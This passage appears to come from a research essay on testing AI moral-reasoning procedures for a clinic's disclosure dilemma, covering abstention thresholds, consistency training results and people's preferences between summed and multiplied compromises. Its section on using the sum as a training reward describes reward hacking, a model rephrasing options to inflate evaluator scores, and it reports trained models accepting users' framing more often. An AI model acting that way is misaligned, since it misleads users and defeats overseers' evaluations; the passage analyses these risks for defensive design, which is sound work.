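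The specialists should judge the ranking separately from the prose, since a well-written answer can end with the wrong option. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to do this. It assesses several parts of moral reasoning separately, including how well a model identifies the relevant features and how it weighs them, so bad weighing shows even in a strong essay. Rubric scores like those in *MoReBench* can support the specialists' judgment but don't show whether the ranking is right.

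### Deciding when to abstain

The deadline leads silence by 16.5 points and telling now by 19.5. Whether those leads are reliable depends on how large the errors in the scores are. If the errors are random and independent, the typical error in each option's sum is about 0.60 times that in one score, and the typical error in the difference between two sums is √2 times larger, or about 0.85 times that in one score. In the test in *Automated Parliaments*, the best evaluator had a typical error of about 22 points. If errors follow a bell curve and we ignore the ends of the scale, the deadline would still come first about 73% of the time with errors that large, and about 96% of the time with a typical error of 10 points. A clinic that required 90% would act on the scores if the typical error were 10 points and refer the case to a person if it were 22.

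The model's default view could also leak into every answer, and repeating the question wouldn't reveal this because the error would be the same each time. Leakage of 17% would be enough to make silence tie with the deadline. The clinic should therefore also try moving every score some way towards the model's default view.

A system that refers every case passes this test trivially, so the clinic has to report how often the system refers cases. The content of the referral also matters. In the clinician's case, a useful referral would name the score that matters most, such as the utilitarian score for the deadline, and ask an expert about it. Only three of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested whether models could tell when they needed more information.

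### More consistent, but not better

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the clearest warning against relying on consistency. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well. They trained the model on 156 dilemmas from four literary classics, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program had confirmed that in each dilemma one could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

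For each dilemma and each of the five theories, the model wrote eight arguments. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, and the arguments it preferred earned a higher reward. When tested on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, the untrained model agreed with people in 78.5% of the cases where it gave the same answer in both orders.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
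|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave firmer verdicts but was no better at questioning what users told it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will learn to do so the easiest way, by accepting the premises in the prompt. Ratings by a larger model from the same family also showed that the trained model accepted the prompt's framing more than before. The researchers trained only one small model, once per setup, so larger models might behave differently.

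Consistency was also easy to get without training. When the researchers showed the original model four carefully chosen example answers, its verdicts changed only 2.1% of the time after a reordering. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

The figures for siding with the storyteller suggest an eighth test. The clinic could describe the infection twice with the same facts, once from the patient's point of view and once from the partner's. The procedure fails if it recommends silence in the patient's version and disclosure in the partner's, even if each recommendation stays the same however the options are ordered.

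The clinic also can't assume that consistency in one role carries over to another. After training, the model changed its verdicts on dilemmas less often, but it became less consistent at judging pairs of arguments. Swapping the order of the two arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. A model that both argues for the theories and scores the options therefore needs a separate test for each job.

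### Using the sum as a training reward

The reward in this study was argument quality. A developer who instead used a credence-weighted sum as the reward would face the same basic problem, because the model would learn whatever raises the scores, and it could raise them without making better decisions.

In the clinician's case, silence earns a reward of 48 and the deadline earns 64.5. Suppose the model describes silence in a way that raises its score by 26 points on both the utilitarian theory and care ethics. Silence then earns 64.9, and training starts to favour it. An increase of 26 points is only slightly more than the evaluators' typical error, and training would try many descriptions and keep the ones that raised the reward.

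Using several theories might not help much. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, the model adopted much the same confident style under all five theories, using "must" more often and "because" less often. If every theory's evaluator favors the same style, that style can raise all the scores at once.

The choice of training cases matters too. The literary dilemmas were designed to leave no compromise between the two duties. A model trained on many such cases gets little practice in finding options like the deadline.

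A developer could reduce these risks by having experts fix the scores for the options before training starts, so that the reward depends on which option the model chooses, not how the model describes it. The developer should also keep some tests out of the reward. Once training rewards the model for giving the same answer in every order, passing the reordering test is no longer good evidence of anything beyond that consistency. The tests that use specialists and changed facts are better to hold back because they depend on the content of the answer.

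Ordinary training already involves a hidden aggregate of this kind. Companies often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Libert and colleagues cite a finding that this implicitly combines the raters' preferences by a Borda rule when the raters differ in ways the training doesn't record. The Borda count depends on which options are on the list, so a model's default view could partly reflect which answers the raters compared.

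### Which compromises people endorse

We can also test a procedure by asking whether people endorse the way it compromises. If most people found its compromises unreasonable, that would count against it, though their judgments wouldn't show which answer is right in any particular case.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares two rules for choosing a compromise. One adds up the benefits to each group, as MEC adds up choiceworthiness, and the other multiplies them, as the Nash bargaining solution does. American adults chose the "best compromise" among three health policies that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario, the first policy cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, and the second cut it by $51 for everyone. The first policy had the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second had the higher product,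 132,651 against 10,201. The third policy was worse by both measures.

When the rules gave different answers, people strongly preferred the product. Without charts, 54% of responses matched the product and 17% matched the sum, where guessing would give 33%. With charts for both rules, 73% matched the product and 11% matched the sum. People preferred the product even when they saw only the chart for the sum.

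The charts helped because the raw numbers were hard to compare. In scenarios where both rules favoured the same policy, people chose it in 42% of responses without charts and 76% with both charts. If the clinic asks patients or staff whether they endorse its compromises, it shouldn't just show them a table of scores.

In the clinician's original case, the sum and the product both favour the deadline. They disagree in the version without care ethics, where the utilitarian theory has a credence of 0.70 and confidentiality 0.30. MEC favours telling now by 70 to 57, but telling now scores 0 on confidentiality, so its product is 0 and the product rule favours the deadline. The people in the study would probably have preferred the deadline too, if they treated theories the way they treated groups.

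That is a big assumption, given Sepielli's point that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. Moore and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to one person uncertain between theories, but the same assumptions may not. Their results are therefore better evidence about a procedure whose credences represent shares of a population than about one whose credences are a single clinician's degrees of belief.

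They also gave the scenarios to GPT-4, which preferred the product even more strongly than people did. But when both rules favoured the same policy and the benefits were all 1, 51 or 101, GPT-4 picked that policy no more often than chance in three of the four conditions. It did better on scenarios with more varied numbers. GPT-4 is an old model, but a program can apply either rule exactly, so there is no reason to have a model do the final step.

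Moore and colleagues also checked how often the two rules disagree in three existing datasets of moral judgments and values. The rules gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one dataset, 89 of 12,600 in another and 3 of 291 in the last, which is at most about 1.5% of the cases in any dataset. If a clinic's cases are similar, errors in the model's scores will probably change more decisions than the choice between adding and multiplying.
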